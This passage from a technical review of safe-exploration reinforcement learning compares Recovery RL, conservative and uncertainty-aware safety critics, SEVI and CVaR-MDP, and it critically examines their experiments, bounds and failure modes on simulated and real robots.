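The threshold also does not limit the probability of an accident. An action with a 35% chance of causing a collision at the next step scores $0.35 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, which is below the threshold, so the robot executes it. A robot that took ten such actions would almost certainly crash.

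A higher discount lets the critic account for violations further in the future, but plots by Thananjeyan and colleagues for the navigation tasks showed that it also made estimated risk rise more gradually near obstacles. When the discount was too high, high risk scores spread so widely that safe and unsafe states were difficult to tell apart. The recovery policy would then interrupt the task policy almost everywhere, and learning would stagnate.

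It is less clear how much the exact threshold matters. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) reports that an SQRL-type critic largely identified the correct safe states in a simple test problem, but that its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues, however, kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds with the discount fixed, while the competing methods were more sensitive to their own settings. A recovery policy may make a slightly early or late switch less harmful, but they checked this on only one task.

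### Why the task policy has to learn from its own proposals

Suppose the goal lies behind a wall on the right. The task policy proposes moving right, the critic's risk estimate for that move is too high, and the recovery policy moves the robot left instead. The obvious way to record this step is to store the move left and its reward. That record is accurate, but it contains no information about what happens when the task policy proposes moving right. The estimated value of moving right stays as high as before, so the task policy keeps proposing it, the recovery policy keeps blocking it, and the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

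Recovery RL solves this by *relabelling* the action. It records the proposed action (right) together with the result of the recovery action (a step to the left, and the reward there). The task policy then learns as if trying to move right near this wall took the robot left. Proposing that move makes no progress, so the policy tries other routes. The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from a separate record of the actions the robot took, because their training depends on the real effects of those actions.

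In the experiments, the method rarely completed an object-extraction task without relabelling. Unlike the pessimistic learner that never tries option B, this learner stagnates because it keeps trying and the safeguard prevents it from learning that its attempts are useless.

The drawback is that the task policy never learns to act safely on its own. When the recovery policy overrides a dangerous proposal, the task policy's training data contain a step in the wrong direction instead of the crash that the proposal would have caused. If the recovery action happens to move the robot closer to the goal, the task policy is even rewarded for the dangerous proposal. The two policies therefore have to be deployed together, because running the task policy alone would remove the safeguard it relied on throughout training.

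Recovery RL also has no formal guarantee about violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the task policy's modified environment keeps changing as the critic and the recovery policy learn, which makes analysis hard. If both stayed fixed after pretraining, the usual theory would apply to the task policy, but it would cover how well the policy learns its task, not how often the robot crashes.

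### What the experiments measured

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. Three were navigation tasks in which the agent knew its position, and a fourth was a maze that the agent observed only through images. In the other two, a robot gripper had to lift a red block out from among others without toppling any of them. In one of these, a second arm also moved back and forth through the workspace.

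The Recovery RL paper compares its method with an unconstrained learner and five earlier safe methods, including SQRL. One of the five subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, but to train a single policy for both reward and safety. All the methods learned the task with the same algorithm, so the comparison mostly tests whether one policy or two should act on the critic's estimates.

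The main score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The earlier methods often completed the task about as many times, but with many more violations. Recovery RL had at least as many successes as the next best method on every task except the one with the moving arm, and it was among the safest on all six.

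The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and rather imprecise cable-driven arms. Using only camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times better than the next best method, but each method had only three runs. Of the earlier methods, the test included only the unconstrained learner and Lagrangian relaxation, which adds a risk penalty to the policy's objective and adjusts its weight automatically. Recovery RL also beat these two methods on a second robot task, in which the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone.

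The researchers then removed parts of the method on one of the block tasks. Performance was much worse without pretraining on recorded violations, but it dropped far less when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. The recorded data evidently contained most of the information about danger that they needed. The dataset for this task had 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained violations. The method still did well with only 1,000 steps, though not with fewer. A random 1,000 would include only about 18 of the steps with violations.

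Model-free recovery worked well in the navigation tasks but performed much worse than model-based recovery in the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that model-based recovery copes better with errors in the critic. This seems plausible, because a network that picks the action with the lowest score will also pick actions that the critic has mistakenly scored too low, while simulating several steps gives the robot more scores to judge by.

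### How much the results establish

A ratio of successes to violations hides how many of each occurred. An agent that never moves scores 1, and so does one that succeeds 500 times and crashes 500 times. A score of about 10 could mean 100 successes and 9 violations, or 19 successes and 1 violation. The paper's separate counts are more informative than its headline ratios, and they support its main claim. The researchers also tuned every method on each task to maximise this ratio. That is fair to the competing methods, but the reported totals leave out the violations that occurred during tuning.

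They also leave out the violations in the recorded data. For the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations, which the researchers caused deliberately on the real machine. In Navigation 1, the agent almost never hit anything while learning the task, but 455 of the 8,000 steps in its recorded data were violations. Such data are less worrying if a person supervises the collection or if the robot has already made the mistakes on other tasks. Even so, Recovery RL moves some of the harm to an earlier stage, and it can't be used where a single violation is unacceptable.

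Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, then, when an accident happened, the critic had usually flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. The warning may have come too late for the policy to do so, because the paper counts late warnings as recovery failures. But short lookahead alone doesn't explain the pattern. The maze settings react only two steps ahead, while model-based recovery in block extraction reacted six steps ahead and had an even higher share of accidents that recovery failed to prevent.

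The paper calls this encouraging, since a robot without a good recovery policy could use the same alarm to call a human supervisor. This would be of limited use if the alarm came only a few steps before the collision. On the surgical robot, the only physical system in the table, it would not have worked at all, because the critic missed every violation and recovery was never active when one happened.

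### How it compares with newer methods

By 2026, a separate recovery policy was a familiar design in robotics. *Recova* (2026), a paper on robots that recover from failed manipulation, cites Recovery RL first in a list of precedents. Other papers that year used parts of Recovery RL as a baseline, and their results depend a good deal on which parts they kept.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, adapted Recovery RL to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that learns only from data produced by the current policy. They kept the relabelling but replaced the learned critic with a safe region around an upright posture, which they widened on a set schedule during training. They also used a recovery controller trained beforehand. They counted falls during training on three simulated walking robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner,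 the adapted method fell 1,298 times on average, compared with 3,899 for PPO without recovery, although the number varied widely between runs. On a model of the Go1 robot dog, it fell 1,753 times instead of 17,458 but earned substantially less reward. On the four-legged Ant, it fell more often than PPO, 51,987 times against 37,600.

When Daneshmand and colleagues tested the Ant's recovery controller from situations that a trained policy had reached, it returned the robot to safety only 70 to 91% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% for the other two robots. The task policy kept leaving the safe region, recovery kept failing, and the policy never learned to stay inside. On another simulated robot, poor controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO without recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery controller's success rate before training the task policy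 with it.

This is not a full test of Recovery RL. In the original method, the switch depends on the action the task policy proposes, so relabelling teaches that policy which actions to stop proposing. In the adapted version, the switch depends only on the state. Once the robot is outside the safe region, every proposal leads to the same recovery action, so the relabelled data can't help the task policy choose between proposals. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that relabelling makes sense for the off-policy learning in Recovery RL, but argue that it biases PPO, which assumes the recorded action caused the recorded result.

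The new method leaves the recovery steps out of PPO's main update and has the task policy imitate recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. On Ant it fell 866 times in training. With the recovery controller switched off afterwards, its task policy still earned a reward of 3,124, compared with 83 for the adapted Recovery RL, so the task policy can learn some caution of its own. The new method had 43 times fewer falls on Ant than PPO, not counting the falls needed to train the recovery controller. If all of those are counted against a single training run, it had half as many falls as PPO.

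Newer work on robot arms has concentrated on the critic. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy learned from demonstrations and improves it by trial and error. Its critic uses a learned model of the environment to simulate the next few steps and add up the predicted violations. When Li, Lei and colleagues replaced this critic with Recovery RL's and kept everything else the same, the number of training episodes with a failure rose in all four simulated tasks. In a task where the robot has to hit a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds, the number rose 92%, from 879 to 1,687. The smallest increase, from 1,915 to 2,175, was well within the variation between runs.

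Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, kept the critic equation and the switch, but added a second reason to switch. Their critic also estimates its own epistemic uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. They compared this with a version that used an ordinary critic and the same recovery policy, and with a learner that had no safeguard. The table gives the number of unsafe events in training, with the final policy's success rate in brackets:

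| Task | No safeguard | Ordinary critic | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 270 (67%) | 220 (75%) | 154 (81%) |
| Moving a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 450 (52%) | 358 (61%) | 310 (67%) |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 56 (71%) | 35 (68%) | 15 (83%) |

The older design reduced unsafe events by about 19 to 38% compared with no safeguard and improved the success rate in both simulated tasks. SEVI reduced unsafe events by a further 13 to 57%. Without the uncertainty trigger, SEVI's results were close to those of the ordinary critic, so the improvement came mainly from switching when the critic was unsure. The real-robot figures average only three three-hour training sessions, but the difference between 35 and 15 events is large compared with the variation between sessions.

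Both of these methods train the task policy on the actions the robot actually took, without relabelling them, and the policy still improves. This is probably because both begin with demonstrations of the task, so the policy has less need to discover for itself that a proposed action won't make progress. Demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because Recovery RL also had some in the block tasks and still failed without relabelling. Both of the newer methods also keep the recovery policy fixed while the task policy learns. Shithil and Liu do this because recovery happens close to failure, where a robot that is still experimenting with how to recover could cause damage.

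Shithil and Liu also tested the critics separately. In the nut task, under the same conditions as in training, the ordinary critic flagged only 23% of the unsafe attempts as unsafe, along with 19% of the safe ones. SEVI's critic flagged 66% of the unsafe attempts and 17% of the safe ones. A recovery policy can't help with unsafe attempts that the critic misses, and each false alarm takes control from the task policy unnecessarily, so later work has tried to correct both kinds of error.

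## Correcting safety critics that underrate or overrate danger

A safety critic that underrates danger allows accidents, while one that overrates it blocks safe actions, which can stall learning no matter how bold the exploration policy is.

Overrating is harder to notice than underrating. Suppose the agent only takes actions that the critic scores below 0.3. If the critic scores an action 0.2 when its true risk is 0.6, the agent takes it and soon has an accident, and training on that accident raises the score. If the critic scores a harmless action 0.5, the agent never takes it, so it never collects the data that would correct the score. Underrating therefore tends to correct itself, though only after safety violations, while overrating can last indefinitely.

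A reward critic can tolerate some errors that a safety critic can't. If every reward estimate is 0.1 too low, the agent still picks the same action, because it only compares actions. But risk estimates are checked against a threshold, so some dangerous actions will pass as safe if every estimate is 0.1 too low. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on learning from recorded data, makes this distinction and also warns that the usual remedy, biasing estimates towards caution, tends to produce worse policies.

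### Why the errors are largest in new territory

Failures are rare in the data. If an agent fails in 3% of its episodes and each episode lasts up to 500 steps, roughly one step in 17,000 contains a failure. The critic has to learn to predict danger from those few steps, and it gets fewer new ones as the agent becomes safer.

Early in training, the agent also keeps reaching states it knows little about, where learned predictions are unreliable (*SHAPO*, 2026). A neural network still scores these states, and it may give a wrong score with high confidence. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) warns that filters built on a learned model of the world can classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training. Its method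 stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost near them, which significantly reduced violations at similar performance. However, the stored states include only dangers the agent has already encountered.

The filter makes the shortage of data worse. It keeps actions that the critic scores as too risky out of the data, so the critic gets no evidence from one side of the boundary it is supposed to learn.

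### Overrating danger on purpose

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to overestimate danger. Their method, CSC, assumes only that the environment signals when a catastrophic failure has happened. Unlike Recovery RL, it doesn't need recorded violations to start with, but without them the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything about danger.

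The critic $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the probability of failure after action $a$ in state $s$. Training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the record of past steps, $\pi$ is the current policy, and the target is the ordinary estimate from the observed outcome and the critic's score for the next step. The squared term keeps the scores close to the data. The first term lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises those of actions that the current policy would choose. It comes from conservative Q-learning, a method that deliberately underestimates reward when learning from recorded data, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed its sign.

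For a critic that stores a separate score for each action, a little calculus gives the result of this training:

$$Q_C(s,a)=\text{target}+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{D(a|s)}-1\right),$$

where $D(a|s)$ is the share of the records from state $s$ in which the agent took action $a$. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.05, and that the policy now steers right 30% of the time, although only 10% of the records do. The score for steering right rises by 0.1. The score for steering left, which makes up 90% of the records and 70% of the policy's choices, falls by about 0.01. Averaged over the policy's choices, danger is overrated, and most of the increase falls on the action that the agent has only recently started to favour.

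This raises the estimated risk most where the critic has the least data, whether or not the action is dangerous. If the agent then steers right more often, the records come to match the policy and the increase fades. If the filter blocks the action, the policy keeps proposing an action the records rarely contain, and the increase persists. CSC also penalises the policy for predicted risk, so the policy will probably stop proposing the action before anyone finds out whether it was safe.

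When a proposed action's score exceeds the threshold, CSC draws up to 100 other actions from the same policy and executes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is also above the threshold. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. If $\hat V$ exceeds $\chi$, the threshold is negative and no score can meet it, because scores are probabilities. The agent then always takes the lowest-scoring of the 100 actions.

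As with model-free recovery, choosing the action with the lowest score favours actions whose risk the critic has underrated. If 100 actions all have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score will be around 0.07. The agent would then execute an action that is much riskier than its score indicates. Deliberately overrating risk offsets some of this underestimate.

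### The bound and what it costs

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance that each new policy fails in an episode during training is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\kappa-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks as the agent collects more data. The term $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overrates danger. The term $\kappa$ accounts for the change in the policy since the previous round. It depends on $\delta$, which limits the size of each update, and on $\epsilon_C$, the largest change in risk the new policy's choices could cause in any state.

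To keep the failure rate below $\chi$, the overestimate $\Delta$ has to be large enough to cancel $\kappa$. The experiments used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and the only value of $\epsilon_C$ that the paper can guarantee in advance is 2. These values make $\kappa$ about 2,800, and cancelling it would take a $\Delta$ of 28, but the critic's scores can't exceed 1. The guarantee could still hold if successive policies differ in risk far less than this worst case, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

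Making $\Delta$ as large as possible would improve the bound but make the method unusable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if the critic greatly overrates danger, no action passes the filter and the agent stops acting. To prevent this, they limited resampling to 100 tries, accepting that the guarantee can then fail early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

A second theorem shows that the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ updates, as it does without a safety limit, but the limit adds a term that grows as $\chi$ gets smaller. At the paper's settings, $\chi$ barely changes this term, so the experiments are better evidence of the trade-off between safety and learning speed. In the experiments, a stricter limit led to fewer failures per episode and a slower rise in reward. A third theorem shows that if $\chi$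 shrinks over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps.

### What Bharadhwaj and colleagues measured

The tests used five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each. In two of them, a point or a car had to reach a goal without spending more than a set time in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, without toppling it in one task and without letting it leave a marked area in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, and every method started from a controller that could already stand.

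CSC reduced the failure rate in training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. The comparison included an unconstrained learner, the same learner with 10 subtracted from its reward for each failure, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces the cost limit at every policy update. It also included a critic adapted from *Leave no Trace*, which used an ensemble of 20 networks to estimate its uncertainty. CSC, CPO and the ensemble all reached failure rates near zero, but CSC did so much earlier.

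Even with $\chi$ set to 0, the agent failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors at the start of training, and report that failures fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, they gave each method 1,000 recorded steps labelled safe or unsafe, which reduced failures for all of them, especially CSC. Both results fit the view that a lack of early examples causes most of the failures, though the evidence is their timing and not a measurement of the critic's error.

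### Overrating danger only where the critic is unsure

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue that a conservative critic also causes stagnation. A policy learns caution from differences between the critic's danger scores for different actions. Suppose a hazard lies to the left of a robot car, and accurate scores would be 0.6 for steering left and 0.1 for steering right. With those scores, the policy learns to steer right. If the critic has pushed both scores close to 1, the policy gets little information about which way to turn, and the predicted danger of moving at all may outweigh the reward.

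Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) presented in *Safe But Not Sorry*, varies the upward push from one example to the next. USC first estimates how strongly the critic's parameters depend on each example in a training batch:

$$u=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's score for that example with respect to the critic's parameters, the $g_i$ are the gradients for the whole batch, and $\delta I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. If 100 examples in the batch have the same gradient, $u$ is about 0.01 for each. If an example's gradient is unlike any other in the batch, $u$ is close to 1.

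The method then multiplies the push by $\log(1+u)$, and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The weight is about 0.01 for each of the 100 similar examples, 0.69 for the unusual one, and 1.39 if the unusual one's predicted cost is also above average. Safe areas with many examples keep accurate scores, so the policy can still distinguish good actions from bad ones there. The printed formula contradicts the paper's explanation, because minimising it would lower the scores of untried actions instead of raising them. The published code should show which version the experiments used.

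Weighting alone doesn't reduce the critic's uncertainty, and Bethell and colleagues note that poorly covered regions could stay over-penalised permanently. USC therefore adds a refinement step that gives each of the most uncertain examples an artificial cost. This is the average cost of nearby examples that the critic predicts confidently, with closer ones counting for more. If two neighbours at distances 1 and 3 have costs of 0.2 and 0.6, the artificial cost is 0.3. USC then trains the critic towards this value but penalises large changes from its previous predictions.

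The refinement assumes that similar situations have similar costs, which is wrong at the edge of a cliff, where one step can change the cost sharply. It also spreads existing information between situations without directing the agent to collect more, so the artificial cost remains a guess until the agent visits those situations.

### What Bethell and colleagues measured

The tests covered six simulated tasks, with five runs each. A car drives to a goal past 9 or 20 hazards in CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, and has to press the right button in CarButton1 and CarButton2. In FetchReach, a robot arm must move smoothly, and in HalfCheetah, a runner has a speed limit. The table gives the average reward per episode during training, followed by the average cost.

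| Task (cost limit) | No safeguard | Ordinary critic | CSC | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
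| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) repeat in the conference version their main claim that USC reduces safety violations by about 40% while keeping or improving reward. The 40% matches the fall in cost on CarButton1 relative to the learner with no safeguard. On the same task, USC's cost was slightly higher than that of either other critic. Its reward was the highest or nearly so on every task except HalfCheetah, where it was a third below the unprotected learner's. USC's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, though only slightly in CarGoal2.

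The other headline figure, an 83% lower error in the cost gradient, comes from CarGoal2, where the researchers compared each critic's map of danger with the true one. The gradient error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for CSC and 0.10 for USC. CSC was the best of the three at separating dangerous areas from safe ones overall, but the worst at showing the direction in which danger increases, which the policy needs. Bethell and colleagues also found that USC's prediction error rose almost steadily with its estimated uncertainty, which is the most direct evidence in either paper that a critic errs most where it has the least data.

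Stagnation was clearest in ten test runs of each trained policy. In CarButton2, the policy trained with the ordinary critic incurred no safety cost but never pressed the button, while the CSC policy succeeded in 80% of runs and the USC policy in all of them. In CarButton1, the success rates were 50%, 70% and 100%, respectively.

These results complicate the argument against conservative critics, because the ordinary critic, which doesn't overrate danger on purpose, stagnated more than CSC did. The weight on predicted cost probably contributed, since this kind of training raises it whenever cost exceeds the limit. Two other methods that adjust such a weight, PID-Lag and RCPO, never succeeded in CarButton1. In CarButton2, PID-Lag never succeeded and RCPO succeeded in 30% of runs.

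USC's success came with many violations in deployment. Its average cost was 20.3 in CarGoal2, 15.9 in CarButton1 and 13.6 in CarButton2, against a limit of 5 in each. CSC's cost in CarButton1 was half as high, at 7.9. The ten runs varied very widely, so the differences in cost between the two policies are uncertain, but neither came close to meeting the limit in these tasks.

Removing the refinement step raised USC's training cost in all six tasks, most clearly in CarButton2, where it rose from 6.32 to 8.02. The full method took up to twice as long to train as the others, for example 20 hours per run instead of 10 in CarGoal2. Bethell and colleagues also rebuilt every method on one standard algorithm and used graded costs instead of a simple failure signal, so their comparison with CSC does not test the original method.

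Other recent work estimates the critic's uncertainty differently or applies pessimism outside the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains several critics and combines their predictions with a CVaR, which emphasizes the highest estimates of danger. *SHAPO* makes the policy's updates pessimistic to account for uncertainty in the policy's parameters as well as the critic's. In its experiments, this adjustment mattered more for safe exploration when applied to the policy than to the critic.

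## CVaR-MDP: optimistic estimates used to learn a risk-averse policy quickly

A critic that overestimates risk can keep an agent away from the data that would correct it. Keramati and colleagues avoid this with CVaR-MDP, an algorithm that looks for the policy with the best CVaR but deliberately underestimates the risk of anything unfamiliar during learning. They give the example of a patient who needs a knee replacement. The patient will have the operation once or twice, and so cares more about the range of results from a single operation than about the average over hundreds. The algorithm should therefore learn a cautious policy from as little experience as possible.

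### Learning the whole range of returns

An ordinary critic stores the average return of each action, which isn't enough to calculate a CVaR. Option B from the earlier example, which pays 3 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, has the same average as an option that always pays 2.85. *Distributional reinforcement learning* instead estimates how likely each possible return is. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

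$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, this distribution depends on three random quantities: the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there onwards. Its average is the ordinary value $Q(s,a)$.

CVaR-MDP builds on C51, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of returns. In one experiment, the grid had 51 points from −50 to 50 in steps of 2. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0 and moves to a state where it predicts a return of −20 with probability 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, that return is worth −19.8 one step earlier. This falls between the grid points −20 and −18, so the algorithm assigns 90% of the 0.3 probability to −20 and 10% to −18. It does the same for every other grid point, then trains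 its network to predict the resulting distribution.

### Moving probability from the worst outcomes to the best

Let $F(x)$ be the estimated probability that the return is at most $x$, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function. Keramati and colleagues lower this function by an amount that depends on $n(s,a)$, the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state:

$$\tilde F(x) = \left(F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\right)^+ \quad \text{for } V_{min} \le x < V_{max}.$$

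Here $V_{min}$ and $V_{max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns, and the constant $c$ sets the degree of optimism. Lowering the function removes probability from the worst outcomes first and moves it to $V_{max}$. The agent then takes the action with the highest CVaR under the altered distribution. The $\sqrt{n}$ comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the empirical distribution of $n$ samples is likely to be from the true distribution.

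Suppose the agent has drawn option B four times and has been unlucky, receiving 0 once and 3 three times. No payoff can exceed 5. With $c = 0.5$, the shift is $0.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.25$.

| Payoff | Observed share | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0% | 25% |

Computed from the observed shares, B's CVaR at the 25% level is 0. Option A always gives a reward of 1, so an agent that relied only on its data would choose A and stop learning about B. After the shift, the worst quarter of B's outcomes is all 3s, so B scores 3 and the agent keeps drawing it. If zeros then occur 5% of the time, B's score eventually settles at its true CVaR of 2.4, and the agent stays with B.

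If zeros really occur a quarter of the time, A is the better choice. B's score then falls to 1 after 36 draws, nine of them zeros, and after one or two more draws the agent returns to A permanently. The agent avoids stagnation, but it has to receive about nine zeros to learn that B is bad.

In a task with many steps, the algorithm applies the shift every time it updates an estimate, so an unfamiliar action several steps ahead also raises the scores of the actions that lead to it. When states are continuous and the agent never sees the same one twice, Keramati and colleagues replace the count with an estimate from a second model, which learns how common each state-action pair is.

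### What the proofs cover

Keramati and colleagues prove two results about a fixed policy. First, the repeated updates converge to a single answer, because the shift never increases the distance between two distributions. Second, if there are finitely many states and actions and $c$ is large enough, the resulting CVaR estimates are at least as high as the true ones, with high probability and at every risk level. Their first experiment had 25 states and two actions, for which the formula in their proof requires $c$ to be about 5 if the chance of error is 5%. They tried values from 0.25 to 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover that experiment.

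Neither result covers an agent that changes its policy as it learns, as the algorithm is meant to do. Keramati and colleagues knew of no proof that distributional updates converge when the agent picks actions by CVaR, and they give no bound on regret or on the number of samples needed to find a good policy. The evidence that the algorithm learns quickly comes from simulations.

### Three simulated tasks

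In the machine-replacement task, an agent moves along a chain of 25 states and chooses at each one whether to replace a machine. Replacing it ends the episode, at a cost that falls from about 23 early in the chain to about 10 at the end. Keeping the machine at the last state costs 8 on average, but the worst quarter of outcomes averages at least 12. The best policy at the 25% level is therefore to wait until the last state and replace the machine there.

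An agent that chose at random would reach the last state only once in about 17 million episodes, because it would have to keep the machine 24 times in a row. CVaR-MDP quickly reached the best possible CVaR. At risk levels of 10% and 50%, it also learned faster than a version that explored with the *ε-greedy* rule, which takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise.

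The second task simulates HIV treatment, where the agent decides every 20 days for 1,000 days whether to give either, both or neither of two types of drug. Keramati and colleagues added noise to the drugs' effects because the original simulator had no randomness, and so no risk to avoid. CVaR-MDP again learned substantially faster than the ε-greedy version. It also learned substantially faster than implicit quantile networks, an existing distributional method, with random exploration.

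In the third task, the agent chooses insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator is an open-source version of one that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. An episode lasts ten hours and includes several meals. The researchers varied the size and timing of the injections at random. They tuned each method on one simulated adult and tested it on three others, which is a stricter test than using the same one for both. CVaR-MDP matched or beat the ε-greedy version on all three.

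They also counted the episodes during training in which blood sugar became severely low or high. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Simulated patient | ε-greedy | CVaR-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6% | 4.2% ± 2.3% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3% | 1.4% ± 0.6% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3% | 1.7% ± 0.6% |

The rate fell by 39% to 63%, although the difference for Adult 4 is within the range of error. Even the lowest rate is about one severe episode per 30 days of simulated treatment, which few doctors would accept while tuning a dose.

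### Why bolder exploration did less harm

Keramati and colleagues describe the reduction in mistakes as a side benefit of learning a safe policy sooner. They did not design the algorithm to explore safely.

Random exploration also takes unnecessary risks. Under the best ε-greedy schedule found, ε started at 0.9 and was still 0.45 after about 345 episodes. Nearly half the doses at that point were random, including some that the agent already had good reason to think were harmful. In the two-option example, an agent that chose at random 10% of the time would draw the bad version of B 500 times in 10,000 rounds. The optimistic agent would draw it fewer than 40 times, because it takes a risk only while it might still learn that the risk is worthwhile.

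The comparison therefore shows that directed exploration does less harm than random exploration, but not that optimism is safe, because neither agent had a safeguard such as a recovery policy or a filter.

The shift can even hide the worst outcomes. With $c = 0.5$, an outcome that occurs in 5% of attempts doesn't affect an action's score until the agent has tried the action 100 times and suffered the outcome about five times. For an outcome that occurs in 1% of attempts, this takes 2,500 attempts and about 25 occurrences. This strongly supports the paper's restriction of the method to outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

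### One agent whose optimism fades

CVaR-MDP has no separate exploration policy. The same agent is optimistic about actions it has rarely tried and becomes risk-averse as it tries them more often. Because it counts visits separately for each action in each state, it can be cautious in familiar situations while still exploring others.

However, the algorithm has no criterion for when the agent is ready to deploy. It trains its network on the shifted distributions, so the estimates remain too favourable wherever data are thin. If engineers stop training early, the execution policy may choose an action because the agent has little data on it. Later methods such as ORAC and COX-Q avoid this by using a separate exploration policy built around a risk-averse one.

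Other researchers have used risk-seeking behaviour to explore while aiming for the best average return. Keramati and colleagues contrast their method with two examples, by Dilokthanakul and Shanahan (2018) and Mavrin and others (2019). This approach can favour an option only because its payoffs vary widely. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the problem with a ten-option bandit in which the best option's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and all the others have a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the best option averages 1.5 and another averages 0. If the agent adds one standard deviation as a bonus, they score 2.5 and 5, so it will prefer the worse option however much data it collects.

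Mavrin and colleagues solve this by multiplying the bonus by $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far, and by measuring only the spread above the median. Their method beat the same learner without the bonus on 12 of 14 hard Atari games, and in a driving simulator it reached near-optimal safety rewards twice as fast. But the multiplier depends on the total number of steps, not on how often the agent has tried the action. By step 10,000 it has fallen to 0.03, so an action the agent first encounters at that point gets almost no bonus.

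CVaR-MDP's shift depends only on the visit count, so an action doesn't get a larger shift for having noisy returns. In the machine-replacement task, a bonus for variance would have drawn the agent towards the risky action it needed to avoid.

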